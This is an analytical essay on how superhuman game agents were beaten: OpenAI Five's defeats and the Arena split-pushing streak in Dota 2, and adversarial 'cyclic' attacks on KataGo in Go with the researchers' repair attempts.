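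Andreas Theodorou, a games researcher at the University of Bath, thought the exploits showed a lack of flexibility, because they would not have troubled a human. Greg Brockman of OpenAI replied that the bot wouldn't fall for the same strategies twice once it had learned them. Both comments appear in The Verge's August 2017 article *Did Elon Musk's AI champ destroy humans at video games?* The two views are compatible. The wand example supports Brockman's point, but a person who loses a tower to a trail of creeps can try something else in the next game, while the bot would keep losing the same way until OpenAI retrained it.

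OpenAI thought it could fix the three tricks as it had fixed the wand, but the team had moved on to five-hero games and did not report doing so. OpenAI wrote that in those games such things "aren't exploits at all", and that the system would have to cope with strange situations it had never seen. Unusual purchases and pulled creeps are a normal part of the full game, and there are too many possibilities for developers to add each one to a list.

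### A line-up chosen to lose

The five-hero team's first big public test was the benchmark in San Francisco on 5 August 2018. Its opponents were Blitz, Cap, Fogged, Merlini and MoonMeander, four of whom had played professionally and all of whom ranked in the top 0.05 per cent of players. Before the match, MoonMeander told PC Gamer that nobody could beat the agents on mechanical skill, and that the humans would need to surprise them with how they used fog, items and their heroes' abilities.

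OpenAI Five beat the human players in the first two games, in about 22 and 25 minutes. For the third, the agents' heroes were chosen by the audience, which deliberately picked a poor lineup. OpenAI Five estimated its chance of winning at 2.9 per cent before the game began. The estimate rose to 17 per cent at one point, but the agents lost after about 36 minutes.

The network had learned to estimate its chances from games between versions of itself, so the 2.9 per cent was roughly its chance with those heroes against an equally strong opponent. Synced described the audience's choice as exploiting a weakness in the agents, but an equally strong opponent would not have needed any trick to beat that lineup. The situation also couldn't arise in a normal draft, where opponents can ban heroes but can't pick them for the other side.

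The line-ups matter just as much for the games the agents won. OpenAI Five drafted its own heroes in those games, then estimated its chances of winning at 95 and 76.2 per cent. If those estimates were right for equally skilled teams, it would have won both games about 72 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.762) from its line-ups alone. Human observers thought the first match-up was about even, so much of the agents' advantage may have come from picking heroes that suited the way they played.

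### Losses to stronger teams

The table lists the main matches played between the benchmark and the following February. The results and lengths come from Berner and colleagues, with lengths rounded to the nearest minute.

| Date | Opponents | OpenAI Five's result | Minutes per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Benchmark team | Won 2, lost 1 | 22, 25, 36 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | Won 1, lost 2 | 17, 49, 39 |
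| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | Lost | 52 |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese professionals | Lost | 46 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | Won 3 | 49, 48, 32 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | Won 4 | 24, 25, 28, 26 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | Won 3 | 17, 32, 28 |

Team Secret, then fourth in the professional rankings, surrendered the first of its private games after 17 minutes and won the next two. Brockman wrote on Twitter that the agents had been "crushed", and that they won the first game while Secret was adjusting to their play. Secret had evidently learned something useful, but OpenAI did not say what. A top team might also have won two of three games without finding a specific weakness.

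In the same message, which The Register reproduced, Brockman said the agents had lost to several non-professional teams the week before. These losses could be the best evidence of an exploit from that summer, since the winners were probably weaker players than the benchmark team. But OpenAI published no details, and the match list in the table's source omits these games. OpenAI also switched the agents to a single courier that week. According to Synced, this made them play worse, so those teams may have faced weaker agents than usual.

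At The International, OpenAI Five played paiN Gaming, one of the tournament's top 18 teams, and then a group of famous Chinese players. A third party provided the line-ups, so the agents did not have the advantage of drafting their own. OpenAI judged that the agents had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game.

Three of the agents began the match against paiN by walking in circles. By about a third of the way through, the agents were winning fights and had more gold. They finished with more kills than paiN but kept losing towers, and paiN finally killed all five of their heroes at once and destroyed the Ancient.

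The agents also started well against the Chinese team and led by nine kills to four. According to The Register's *Game over, machines* (2018), the agents later lost two towers while fighting Roshan. The teams had similar numbers of kills and towers at 23 minutes, but the humans then built a large lead in gold.

Much of that lead came from a plan the agents did little to stop. One Chinese player spent the game collecting resources for his hero while his four teammates kept the agents occupied. By the end, his hero was strong enough to help win the decisive fights. In The Verge's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 defeat is still a win for artificial intelligence*, Michael Cook calls this a natural style for humans but "extreme long-term planning" for the agents.

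This is hard to call an exploit, because the plan is standard and the players were among the best in the world. They might well have beaten a human team of the agents' general strength in the same way. To know whether it was an exploit, OpenAI would have had to see whether ordinary players could also win with it, and nobody tried this at The International.

### Falling behind

All three of the agents' wins in August 2018 took 25 minutes or less, and all five of their losses took more than 35. Wins averaged about 21 minutes and losses about 44. These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the humans ended the three games they lost early by surrendering.

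Berner and colleagues attribute this pattern to the agents' preference, early in training, for large fights over collecting resources for later. If the agents gained an advantage, they often won in under 20 minutes, but they had "no way to recover from falling behind". An opponent could put them behind by avoiding fights early on. This was the closest thing to a general method for beating that year's five-hero team, though only strong teams are known to have used it.

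Commentators at The International guessed that the agents played for a safe, narrow win over a risky, large one, and so did not take the risks a losing team needs to take. Another possibility is that the agents had less practice with the later stages of long games. In comments passed on by gwern, Cook noticed them misusing a Refresher Shard, which makes a hero's spells and items available again at once. He thought they had probably seldom had one, because the item appears only after Roshan's third death. He also saw them make more strange decisions as they came under pressure. One hero used an important spell with no enemies nearby, and another cast a disabling spell on a single creep.

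### Smaller weaknesses

Some of the agents' mistakes looked like openings for an exploit, but it isn't clear that any of them decided a game.

In the second benchmark game, which the humans lost, they cut off an agent's escape with Earthshaker's Fissure, a spell that raises a long ridge of rock. The agent stood still instead of looking for another way out. PC Gamer shows this happening once. If it had happened every time, players could have used Earthshaker to kill one hero after another.

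PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players* (2018) reports that both teams at The International took time out to trap agents in situations they couldn't escape. The article treats this as teasing and does not describe the traps. Its account suggests that the Fissure incident was not a one-off, and that professionals could find such situations within a single game.

The agents struggled with invisible heroes mainly when the heroes were leaving a fight, as at the benchmark, because the agents had to guess where an unseen hero had gone. A hero who attacks becomes visible, so the agents then need only react quickly. When invisible heroes attacked them at The International, they responded faster than a person could.

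The agents still placed wards poorly. Synced reports that they tended to put wards in areas they could already see, where an observer ward reveals nothing new until the team loses its other vision of the area.

According to Synced, the agents spent too much time checking on Roshan and attacked whenever they saw a chance. This seems to have been a side effect of randomizing his health in training. In training he might be nearly dead, so a visit was often worthwhile, but in a real match he starts with full health. Spectators at the paiN match saw the agents linger outside his lair while the rest of the map was open to their opponents.

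In an interview for The Outline's *Researchers want to make an AI that can destroy human beings*, Brockman warned against explaining a defeat by pointing to odd behaviour. He recalled a semi-professional who kept beating the one-on-one bot and blamed its strange habits. A week later the player lost, and he never won again, though the habits were still there. Brockman's argument was that training would have removed them if they had mattered. (OpenAI's 2017 timeline tells a similar story about a much weaker player, one near the bottom 15 per cent, and the bot took about a month to overtake him.)

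Brockman's story is a good reason not to attribute the Chinese team's win to a few wasted spells. But a habit that makes no difference in self-play can still matter a great deal against people, because training removes a bad habit only if some opponent in training exploits it. The one-on-one bot, for example, became good enough to beat the world's best players but was still weak to creep pulling, because the copies it trained against did not pull creeps.

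### How OpenAI explained the losses

Before The International, OpenAI estimated its chance of winning at 30 to 40 per cent. If that estimate applied to each game independently, the agents had a 36 to 49 per cent chance of losing both games, so their two losses were not very surprising.

In its report on the tournament, OpenAI cited much better opponents and line-ups from a third party, but did not blame the new courier rule. Brockman seemed less sure two days later, when he told The Outline that one difference had been the loss of the healing supplies that had let the agents keep attacking.

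Berner and colleagues write that OpenAI's team also made risky changes to the training settings in the final days. The team knew its agent was probably not as good as the best humans and hoped for a sudden improvement. Filip Wolski of OpenAI told The Register that after the loss to paiN, the team reduced the rewards for things like kills and gold so that the agents would concentrate on winning. The agents had only a day to learn from this change before the next match. Berner and colleagues later concluded that people under time pressure are not good at choosing training settings.

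None of these explanations involves a particular strategy that the agents could not counter. OpenAI mainly thought the agents needed to become stronger, and they did over the following months.

### Ten wins in a row

Between October 2018 and February 2019, OpenAI Five won all ten of its listed games against professional teams. It beat Team Lithium twice with the line-ups from The International, so it no longer needed a favourable draft. Those games lasted 49 and 48 minutes, which shows that the agents could now win long games, but not whether they ever came back from behind.

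Berner and colleagues report that the agents also began to give more of the team's resources to their strongest heroes, as the Chinese players had done. When they were behind, they now avoided fights and collected gold. They had developed this style through self-play, without training on the games they had lost.

OpenAI attributed the improvement mainly to more training. By the following April, the agents had played about four and a half times as much Dota 2 as they had by The International, and the newest version beat the August version in 99.9 per cent of games. The comparison somewhat favoured the newer version, because the games used rules that only that version had trained with.

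The private matches were better evidence of strength than of robustness. Each team played only three or four games, and its players were trying to win a practice match rather than test many strange ideas. In August 2017 the one-on-one bot had an even better record against professionals, but visitors with much lower ratings still found ways to beat it. As of February 2019, the public had not had a similar chance to play against the five-hero team.

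## What the public test of April 2019 found

OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none on 13 April 2019. Five days later OpenAI opened the agent to the public in a test called the Arena. The agent won over 99 per cent of its games there, but lost ten in a row to one team.

According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG chose its first line-up because it thought the agents were weak against early ambushes and randomness. Topson, who plays the middle lane, took the invisible hero Riki. About five minutes in, the agents lost three heroes in quick succession, and Berner and colleagues show that the agent's estimate of its chances of winning dropped. At around 18 minutes the agents killed three of OG's heroes, gathered in the middle lane and attacked. The estimate rose to 95 per cent, and the agents won.

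gwern pointed out that OG never put the agents far behind, so the match gave no sign of whether they could now recover from a losing position. N0tail of OG thought his team could do better with practice. Irpan quotes him saying after the match that OG would certainly win at least one game out of five, and would win "very very reliably" if it could play fifty. N0tail also thought the agents had exploitable flaws in how they dealt with vision. Irpan expected somebody in the Arena to find a surprise strategy, as visitors had done against the one-on-one bot.

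### Four days against the public

It is hard to infer much from two games. Even if OG had a 30 per cent chance of winning each one, it would have lost both 49 per cent of the time. OpenAI knew that clever strategies could beat its one-on-one bot, and it used the Arena to find out how far this was also true of the five-hero agent.

The public test ran for about 78 hours, from 6 p.m. Pacific time on Thursday 18 April until just before midnight on Sunday 21 April. Anyone with an account on Steam, Valve's game platform, could request a server and play against the agents, with the same pool of 17 heroes as OG. People could also play alongside the agents in a cooperative mode, which was more popular.

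The agent did not change during the test. In nadipity's Q&A, held while the Arena was open, a developer said that OpenAI had exported a fixed copy a few days earlier. The original was still training against itself, but the team thought a newer copy would not be improved enough to justify the technical risk. The agent did not train on the Arena games either. The developer said that, with OpenAI's methods, millions of self-play games would have drowned them out.

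A strategy that worked on Friday would therefore still work on Sunday, and players shared strategies on Reddit and Discord. Vice's *We Will Win* quotes the Swedish player Wagamama encouraging them: "They are not learning, but we humans are."

Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. The agent won 7,215 of them, or 99.4 per cent, and lost 42. This counts every abandoned game as a win for the agent, and players abandoned 3,140, sometimes straight after the draft. Without those games, the win rate is

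4,075 / (4,075 + 42) ≈ 0.990

or 99.0 per cent, and the loss rate rises from 0.6 to 1.0 per cent. Most people who quit were probably losing, though Berner and colleagues think a few had technical or personal reasons. If everyone had played to the end, the agent's win rate would probably have been somewhere between the two figures.

Most teams had little chance to learn. Teams played 2.3 games on average and finished only 1.3. N0tail thought even OG would need dozens of games to win reliably. A team that lost its first game could try one new idea but hardly had time to improve it.

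Teams that won at least once seem to have played more games than the others. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives their combined win rate as 24 per cent. If that covers all their games, their 42 wins imply about 175 games, or six to eight per team. Practice may have helped them, but strong teams may also have been more willing to keep playing. The winning players were strong, with an average matchmaking rating of 6,500, while OpenAI put a rating of about 5,000 at the 95th percentile.

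Players shared what they learned, so the agent might have lost more often as the weekend went on. Press reports from different stages allow a rough check. GamesBeat reported that the first loss came in game 459, and WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reported that three teams had won by game 1,000. Vice counted nine losses in 1,932 games, including a suspicious seven-minute loss that OpenAI was investigating.

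| Games played | Total losses | Loss rate since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 458 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.6% |
| 1,932 | 9 | 0.6% |
| 7,257 | 42 | 0.6% |

OpenAI Five's loss rate hardly changed after the first few hours. Excluding the team that won ten games, it was only about 0.4 per cent in the last period. So shared knowledge apparently did not help the average team much, although weaker teams may have joined later and hidden some improvement.

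### Conflicting counts

News reports gave different totals for the same weekend. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) repeats OpenAI's own tally. The Verge also covered the weekend, in *Feeble humans prove no match for OpenAI's Dota 2 gods*.

| Count | Reported figures | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's wins | 7,215 in most reports; 4,075 in GamesBeat | GamesBeat left out abandoned games but kept the 99.4% win rate that includes them |
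| Teams that won a game | 29 in Berner and colleagues; 22 in The Verge; 42 in WIN.gg | WIN.gg probably mistook 42 games for 42 teams |
| Teams with three or more wins in a row | Four in Engadget; two in WIN.gg | Unclear |
| Players in both modes | 30,937 in Engadget; 39,356 in Berner and colleagues and GamesBeat | Unclear |

WIN.gg also gives separate totals of 15,019 competitive and 18,689 cooperative players. These add up to 33,708, which would match OpenAI's figure of 30,937 if 2,771 people played in both modes. The figure of 39,356 is larger than the sum, so overlap can't explain it. It may include people who registered but never played.

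The figure of 29 winning teams does not fit the reported streaks. According to Engadget, one team won ten games in a row and three others won three each. Those 19 wins leave 23 for all other teams, too few for the 25 other winners that a total of 29 would require. The Verge's figure of 22 winning teams does fit. With either figure, fewer than one team in a hundred beat the agent.

### How one team won ten games in a row

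ONE Esports, a gaming news site, describes the winning strategy but doesn't name the team behind the streak or say how many other games it played. Neither do GamesBeat, Engadget or Berner and colleagues. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, was the first to beat the agent, winning in about 45 minutes, but none of these reports connects Alpha Red with the streak.

The ten-win team relied on split-pushing. The agents failed to catch the lone attackers or to defend enough places at once.

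OpenAI Five's bots were able to move around the map. Against OG, they switched lanes much more often than human teams do, looking for kills, according to the statistics site Dotabuff. Their trouble against teams that kept refusing to fight more likely came from training, since self-play probably gave them little practice against such teams.

OpenAI's developers were more cautious about this explanation. In nadipity's Q&A, one said the agents' strategies were much more varied than a five-hero push. Another said nobody could measure how big a step it would be for the agents to go from such pushes to split-pushing. OpenAI did not report how often split-pushing occurred in self-play.

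The human players also killed the agents' creeps on their way to the base, a tactic called cutting creeps. This kept backdoor protection active, so agents that reached a tower without creeps were slow to destroy it, while other human players attacked elsewhere.

The agents could have gone back to protect the next wave or killed the player who was cutting it. No script prevented either, since the network controlled movement and attacks. The network received each visible building's health over the previous 16 steps, so it had some information about whether it was healing. Training again seems the most likely cause. Dotabuff reports that against OG, the agents almost always had their creeps well forward in the lanes. If that was also usual in self-play, they would rarely have had to attack without creeps.

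Invisibility helped the team's players escape ambushes and let them attack buildings and get away. The agents had struggled against invisible heroes who fled since 2018. In a tweet that ONE Esports quotes, Brockman listed invisibility among the things the agent could still learn, but he called scripted components "a clear weakness that won't change with training".

Scripts probably contributed to the agents' trouble with invisible heroes. Away from its towers, a team usually needs an item such as a sentry ward to reveal an invisible hero, and scripts bought the agents' items. A developer said in the Q&A that wards came under the script for consumables, or items that a hero uses up. Berner and colleagues write that the agents stopped buying consumables "after a certain time in the game", without saying when. In a long game, the agents may have run out of wards just as the split-pushers reached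 their base. Berner and colleagues mention only observer wards when they describe ward placement, so it is unclear whether the script bought sentry wards at all.

OpenAI had experimented with letting the agent learn which items to buy. A developer called the results promising, but the team ran out of time to use learned item buying against OG or in the Arena.

The human players finished the game by buying items that do extra damage to buildings and quickly destroying the Ancient once it was exposed. ONE Esports says the agents did not react strongly enough to protect it.

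The cause of this failure is unknown. It was probably not the reward, because late in a game winning or losing counted for far more than destroying towers or barracks. The agent may have had little experience of opponents who avoided its heroes and went straight for its Ancient. It may also have acted as if it would destroy the other Ancient first, which would often have been reasonable in self-play but not against a team that was cutting its creeps.

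Vice reports that Wagamama's team noticed another mistake. The agents never tried to deny towers, which means destroying their own nearly dead towers so that the enemy earns less gold. Brockman told Vice that the winning teams exploited every weakness they could find, slowly built up resources, and above all would "never engage Five in a fair fight".

### Luck, skill or an exploit

To see whether the ten wins could have been luck, suppose that a team has the same chance of winning every game and that the games are independent.

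| Chance of winning one game | Chance of winning ten in a row |
|---|---|
| 1% (average for finished games) | About 1 in 80 quintillion |
| 24% (average for teams with a win) | About 1 in 1.6 million |
| 50% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 74% | About 1 in 20 |
| 93% | About 1 in 2 |

These odds are slightly too low, because a streak could have begun at any point in the Arena. But even with 7,257 possible starting points, the chance of a ten-game streak at the average win rate is less than one in ten quadrillion. At a win rate of 24 per cent, over the roughly 175 games that winning teams played, the chance is about one in 9,000. One or two three-game streaks would be unsurprising at that rate, so the other teams' streaks need no special explanation.

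The ten-win team might have been much better than the other winners. That probably explains part of its success, since avoiding fights with five very fast opponents for a whole game takes skill and discipline. Split-pushing is also a normal answer to teams that attack as a group, so the team may have kept winning just by playing good Dota 2.

The team that won ten games in a row did far better than even professional strength would predict. Counting the OG match, OpenAI Five had won its last twelve listed games against professional teams. If professionals playing normally had a 25 per cent chance of winning each game, they would have had only about a 3 per cent chance of losing all twelve. They played some of those games against earlier, presumably weaker versions, which makes their record look even worse.

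The other explanation is that the team had found an exploit that it could repeat because the agent never adapted. This seems more likely to be the main reason. The winning tactics targeted particular failures of this agent, and a human team that lost two or three games to them would probably have started guarding its Ancient.

The strength of the exploit is still unknown. If the team played only those ten games, its true win rate was probably at least 74 per cent, which would put the agent's exploitability (the most an ideal opponent could gain against it) at 0.48 or more on the scale from 0 to 1. But the team may have lost many other games before or after the streak, and it stands out partly because it had the best record among thousands.

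Brockman was more positive, telling GamesBeat that the community had catalogued every weakness but that nobody had found "easy-to-execute exploits" of the kind that beat hand-written bots. The Arena's results are consistent with this. In 2017, visitors could beat the one-on-one bot by getting its creeps to follow them around, but no comparable trick seems to have worked against the five-hero agent.

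In an interview with Vice early in the Arena, Brockman asked whether top teams could learn to beat the agent consistently, and whether people could find exploits that would let even low-ranked teams win. The streak suggests that at least one skilled team did learn to beat it consistently. There is no evidence that low-ranked teams could do the same. OpenAI could have tested this by teaching the ten-win strategy to players of different ratings, but it did not report doing so.

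Brockman also told GamesBeat that the Arena gave OpenAI more confidence that it could make future AI systems robust and hard to subvert. That conclusion goes well beyond the results. The players had less than four days and most teams finished one or two games, yet one team still worked out how to win repeatedly. In a longer test, more teams might have done the same, or players might have found a simpler version of the strategy.

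### Whether the 2018 restrictions caused the weakness

Wards and invisibility had been back in the game for nine months by the time of the Arena. The agent played about 35,000 of its 45,000 years of Dota after The International in August 2018, so it had plenty of opportunity to learn both mechanics. Any lasting effect of the restriction would therefore have to be indirect.

The agent may have formed habits in the restricted game and never lost them. Ambushes are harder to see coming without observer wards, so staying in a group might have been safer. Berner and colleagues write that the agent's style moved closer to human play while "maintaining many of the characteristics learned early on".

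The winning strategy gives only limited support to this idea. Lanes, creeps, towers and the Ancient were all part of the June 2018 game, so missing mechanics can't directly explain why the agents failed to stop split-pushing, protect their creeps or defend their base. The lack of Boots of Travel, the teleporting item that helps with split-pushing, may have mattered more here than the lack of wards. Neither side had the boots until July 2018, but the agents had trained with them for as long as they had trained with wards.

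The strategy's use of invisibility and N0tail's complaint about vision fit the theory best. If the agent was still catching up on mechanics it had learned late, though, its use of them should have improved over time, but one developer had the impression that its warding had got worse. The shopping script could also have caused trouble with invisible heroes, regardless of what the agent had played first.

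Rerun, the second agent, offers a more direct comparison because it had wards and invisibility from its first game. Berner and colleagues had successive versions of Rerun estimate the chance of winning throughout the first OG game. As Rerun improved, its estimates converged on those of the original agent, despite their different training. If the restricted game had permanently distorted how the original agent evaluated games, the two sets of estimates might have stayed apart. But OG did not win that game by avoiding fights and attacking an undefended base, and OpenAI did not report whether Rerun could stop a team that used those tactics.

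## Whether other superhuman game agents have the same weakness

The fog of war probably helped the team that beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row, because the agents often couldn't see the lone attackers. But an agent can be just as exploitable in a game like Go, where both players see the whole board. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays well above the level of the best humans. In 2022 researchers trained a program that beat KataGo in 97 per cent of games, even though a novice could beat the program they trained.

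### Training an attacker

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. Players may also pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

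KataGo learned through self-play, as OpenAI Five did, but it also searches ahead before each move. The search explores possible continuations using KataGo's network, which suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines per move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze KataGo and trained a second program only to beat it. This attacker started with random parameters and learned only from its own moves, because also learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore needed to feed positions into the network and read its outputs, but they didn't need to see its parameters.

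An attacker with random parameters would have lost every game to the full-strength KataGo, so the attacker first played an early version that did not search. As its win rate rose, it faced later versions and more search.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It took one corner and left stray stones in KataGo's territory. Human players would agree that those stones could not survive and remove them, but the computer rules that KataGo used left them on the board, so the territory around them did not count. On average, KataGo predicted a win by about 134 points just before it passed, and then lost by 86. The attacker, trained with 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo, won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. A version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through its training, also playing without search, lost every game to an opponent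 that played random legal moves.

How much this matters outside computer rules is debatable, as with the AlphaZero exploit that Timbers and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues therefore stopped KataGo from passing whenever that could still change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,600 test games. They trained a new attacker against this protected version, and it found a weakness unrelated to scoring.

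### Capturing a ring of stones

The new attacker gets KataGo to build a group that loops around and connects to itself, then captures the loop. In the simplified position below, X is KataGo and O is the attacker. The outer O stones connect to more O stones beyond the diagram.

```
. O O O O O .
O X X X X X O
O X O O O X O
O X O b O X a
O X O O O X O
O X X X X X O
. O O O O O .
```

KataGo's 16 stones form a ring with one liberty left, at a. If the attacker plays there, it captures all 16. If it is KataGo's turn, KataGo can capture the eight O stones inside the ring by playing at b, their last liberty, which gives it plenty of room to survive. A human who had played for a few months would probably see this, but KataGo often plays somewhere else.

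In real games, the ring is larger and KataGo usually makes its fatal mistake several moves before the capture. In a typical game described by Wang and colleagues, the attacker opened badly, and before move 10 KataGo rightly estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent. At move 20 the attacker began a small group that looked dead, and KataGo surrounded it. From move 74 the attacker slowly surrounded KataGo's surrounding stones, which KataGo could still have saved until move 189. In most games that the attacker wins, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent until very late, often until one move before the capture.

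KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested an explanation in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. The network may judge whether a group is safe by passing information about liberties from each stone to its neighbours. This would give the right answer in over 99.9 per cent of positions, so training would do little to replace it with a more complicated method. In a ring of stones, though, the information could travel round the ring, and the network might count the same liberties more than once. Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that something like this was happening.

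### More search helps, but not enough

Wang and colleagues tested the attacker against KataGo with different amounts of search. The attacker itself used 600 visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than any human, and at 10 million visits it takes over an hour per move on an expensive home computer. The last two rates each come from only 50 games, so they are imprecise. The true rate behind the 72 per cent figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent.

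On the exploitability scale used earlier, where 1 is the worst possible, a 97.3 per cent win rate against KataGo gives 0.973 − 0.027, or about 0.95. The rough lower bound for OpenAI Five, based on one team's ten wins, was 0.48. These figures don't show that KataGo was more exploitable, because nobody trained a program to attack OpenAI Five.

More search corrects many of the mistakes. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it preferred a winning move in eight of them. But the attacker also adapted to deeper search. An early version, trained against at most 256 visits, got KataGo to make its fatal mistake an average of about 6.4 moves before the capture. For the final version, trained against up to 131,072 visits, the average was 8.4, so KataGo had to look further ahead to see the danger. In five positions from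 games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

The attacker is otherwise a poor Go player. It played over 2,300 games on a public server and was ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. Tony Wang, a novice, won both his games against it, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Training had found a strategy that was good against KataGo but bad against nearly everyone else, which can happen when an agent learns a best response to a flawed opponent.

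### Pelrine repeats the attack by hand

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then tried the strategy himself, without computer help during play. According to *Human games*, the project's page of game records, he beat JBXKata005, then the strongest bot available on the KGS Go server, in 14 of 15 games. In the other game he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

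Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits a move, and he won six of nine games against Leela Zero when it used 4,096. He beat JBXKata005 after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would beat practically any human or machine. Shin Jin-seo, one of the world's best players, beat KataGo by two games to one in 2026, but he had a two-stone advantage and apparently didn't use the cyclic attack.

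His method is to place a small group, let the program surround it, and then surround the program's stones in turn, making their capture certain before the program responds to the threat. He also has to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game, so the attack still takes some skill.

Pelrine didn't need KataGo's parameters, its network's outputs or many practice games. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. But a machine had to find the strategy first. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts practised with it, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used this weakness against it before.

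This should lower our confidence in agents that survive human testing. If a few years of everyday use did not reveal the ring attack, then a few dozen games against an expert who is looking for weaknesses can easily miss something just as serious. (Most people who used KataGo were trying to learn from it, though, and not to break it.)

Go also shows that this kind of weakness can occur without the two features of Dota 2 that make OpenAI Five hard to interpret. Go has no hidden information, and KataGo learned the game with all its mechanics in place.

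### Three attempts at repair

Wu began repairing KataGo in December 2022. He started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way, and later raised this to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023 the original attacker lost all 50 games against KataGo with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the repaired network, and it won 47 per cent of games against that network with 4,096 visits.

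In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether more training of this kind, or a different approach, would work. They trained new attackers against each of three defences.

The first defence was Wu's training of KataGo on cyclic positions. By December 2023 this training had run for a year, but a new attacker still won 65 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the latest attacks to the training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which made bigger rings and won 75 per cent of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo.

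The December version of KataGo also had a different weakness. It would needlessly give away two stones, expecting to capture one back, when a rule against repeating earlier positions made that capture illegal. It did this even though its network received an input showing which moves the rule forbade. An attack exploiting this won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

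For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo. With enough search, the final version beat all the earlier attackers, but the attacker from the last round won 59 per cent of games against it at 4,096 visits.

The researchers also trained a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions, using less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the defender. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The defence therefore made some attacks harder, though the final-round attacker still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

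The last defence was a different kind of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. Based on Wu's explanation, this might cause the problem. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. It reached about the level of a top professional. The original attacker, which had never trained against it, still won 2.5 per cent of games, and a version adapted to the transformer won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits.

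| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing, as a share of defender's | Pelrine's attempt by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits | 13% | Won at 4,096 visits |
| Cyclic positions in training, May 2024 | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% | Not reported |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% | Not reported |
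| Transformer network | 78% at 65,536 | 467% | Won at 65,536 visits |

The transformer's attacker used more computing than its target mainly because the researchers trained the transformer for such a short time.

Pelrine's experience shows that some attacks are much easier than others for people to carry out. With the larger ring, he beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. An attack with a more complicated ring took him over 20 attempts at 512 visits. He could copy the two-stone trick only when KataGo didn't look ahead, because the trick requires KataGo to search the area just enough to offer the stones but not enough to find the consequences. He found the transformer the easiest to beat.

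People see all these rings as the same trick, and anyone who can stop one can almost certainly stop the others, but KataGo learned to handle each new version without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues illustrate this with the transformer on an 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9 per cent. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7 per cent.

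Since changing the network did not help, the researchers think self-play is a likely cause. A program that only plays copies of itself may settle on a way of judging groups that works against those copies, and its training may not test that method on strange positions. The researchers also found that both the transformer and a comparable convolutional network became more vulnerable to the cyclic attack as they grew stronger in training. This is evidence against the idea that superhuman agents just need more of the same training.

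Attacking took 18 times as much computing as defending in the nine-round experiment. Tseng and colleagues conclude that training against a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might work if somebody could produce the attacks with less computing. They also suggest letting the defender keep learning while opponents look for exploits. The Arena would have given OpenAI too few human games to train OpenAI Five this way.

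### KataGo in 2026

*ResTNet* (2024) describes another attempt to fix the weakness, using a network that combines convolutional and transformer parts. Tseng and colleagues report that it was more robust on a set of cyclic positions than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable.

According to the training log on KataGo's website, new networks were released in March and April 2026, and the second became KataGo's strongest. The log does not include any test of them against cyclic attacks. The site's ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, which may inflate the ratings slightly, according to the site. Like OpenAI's TrueSkill ratings, they do not measure weaknesses that only other opponents exploit.

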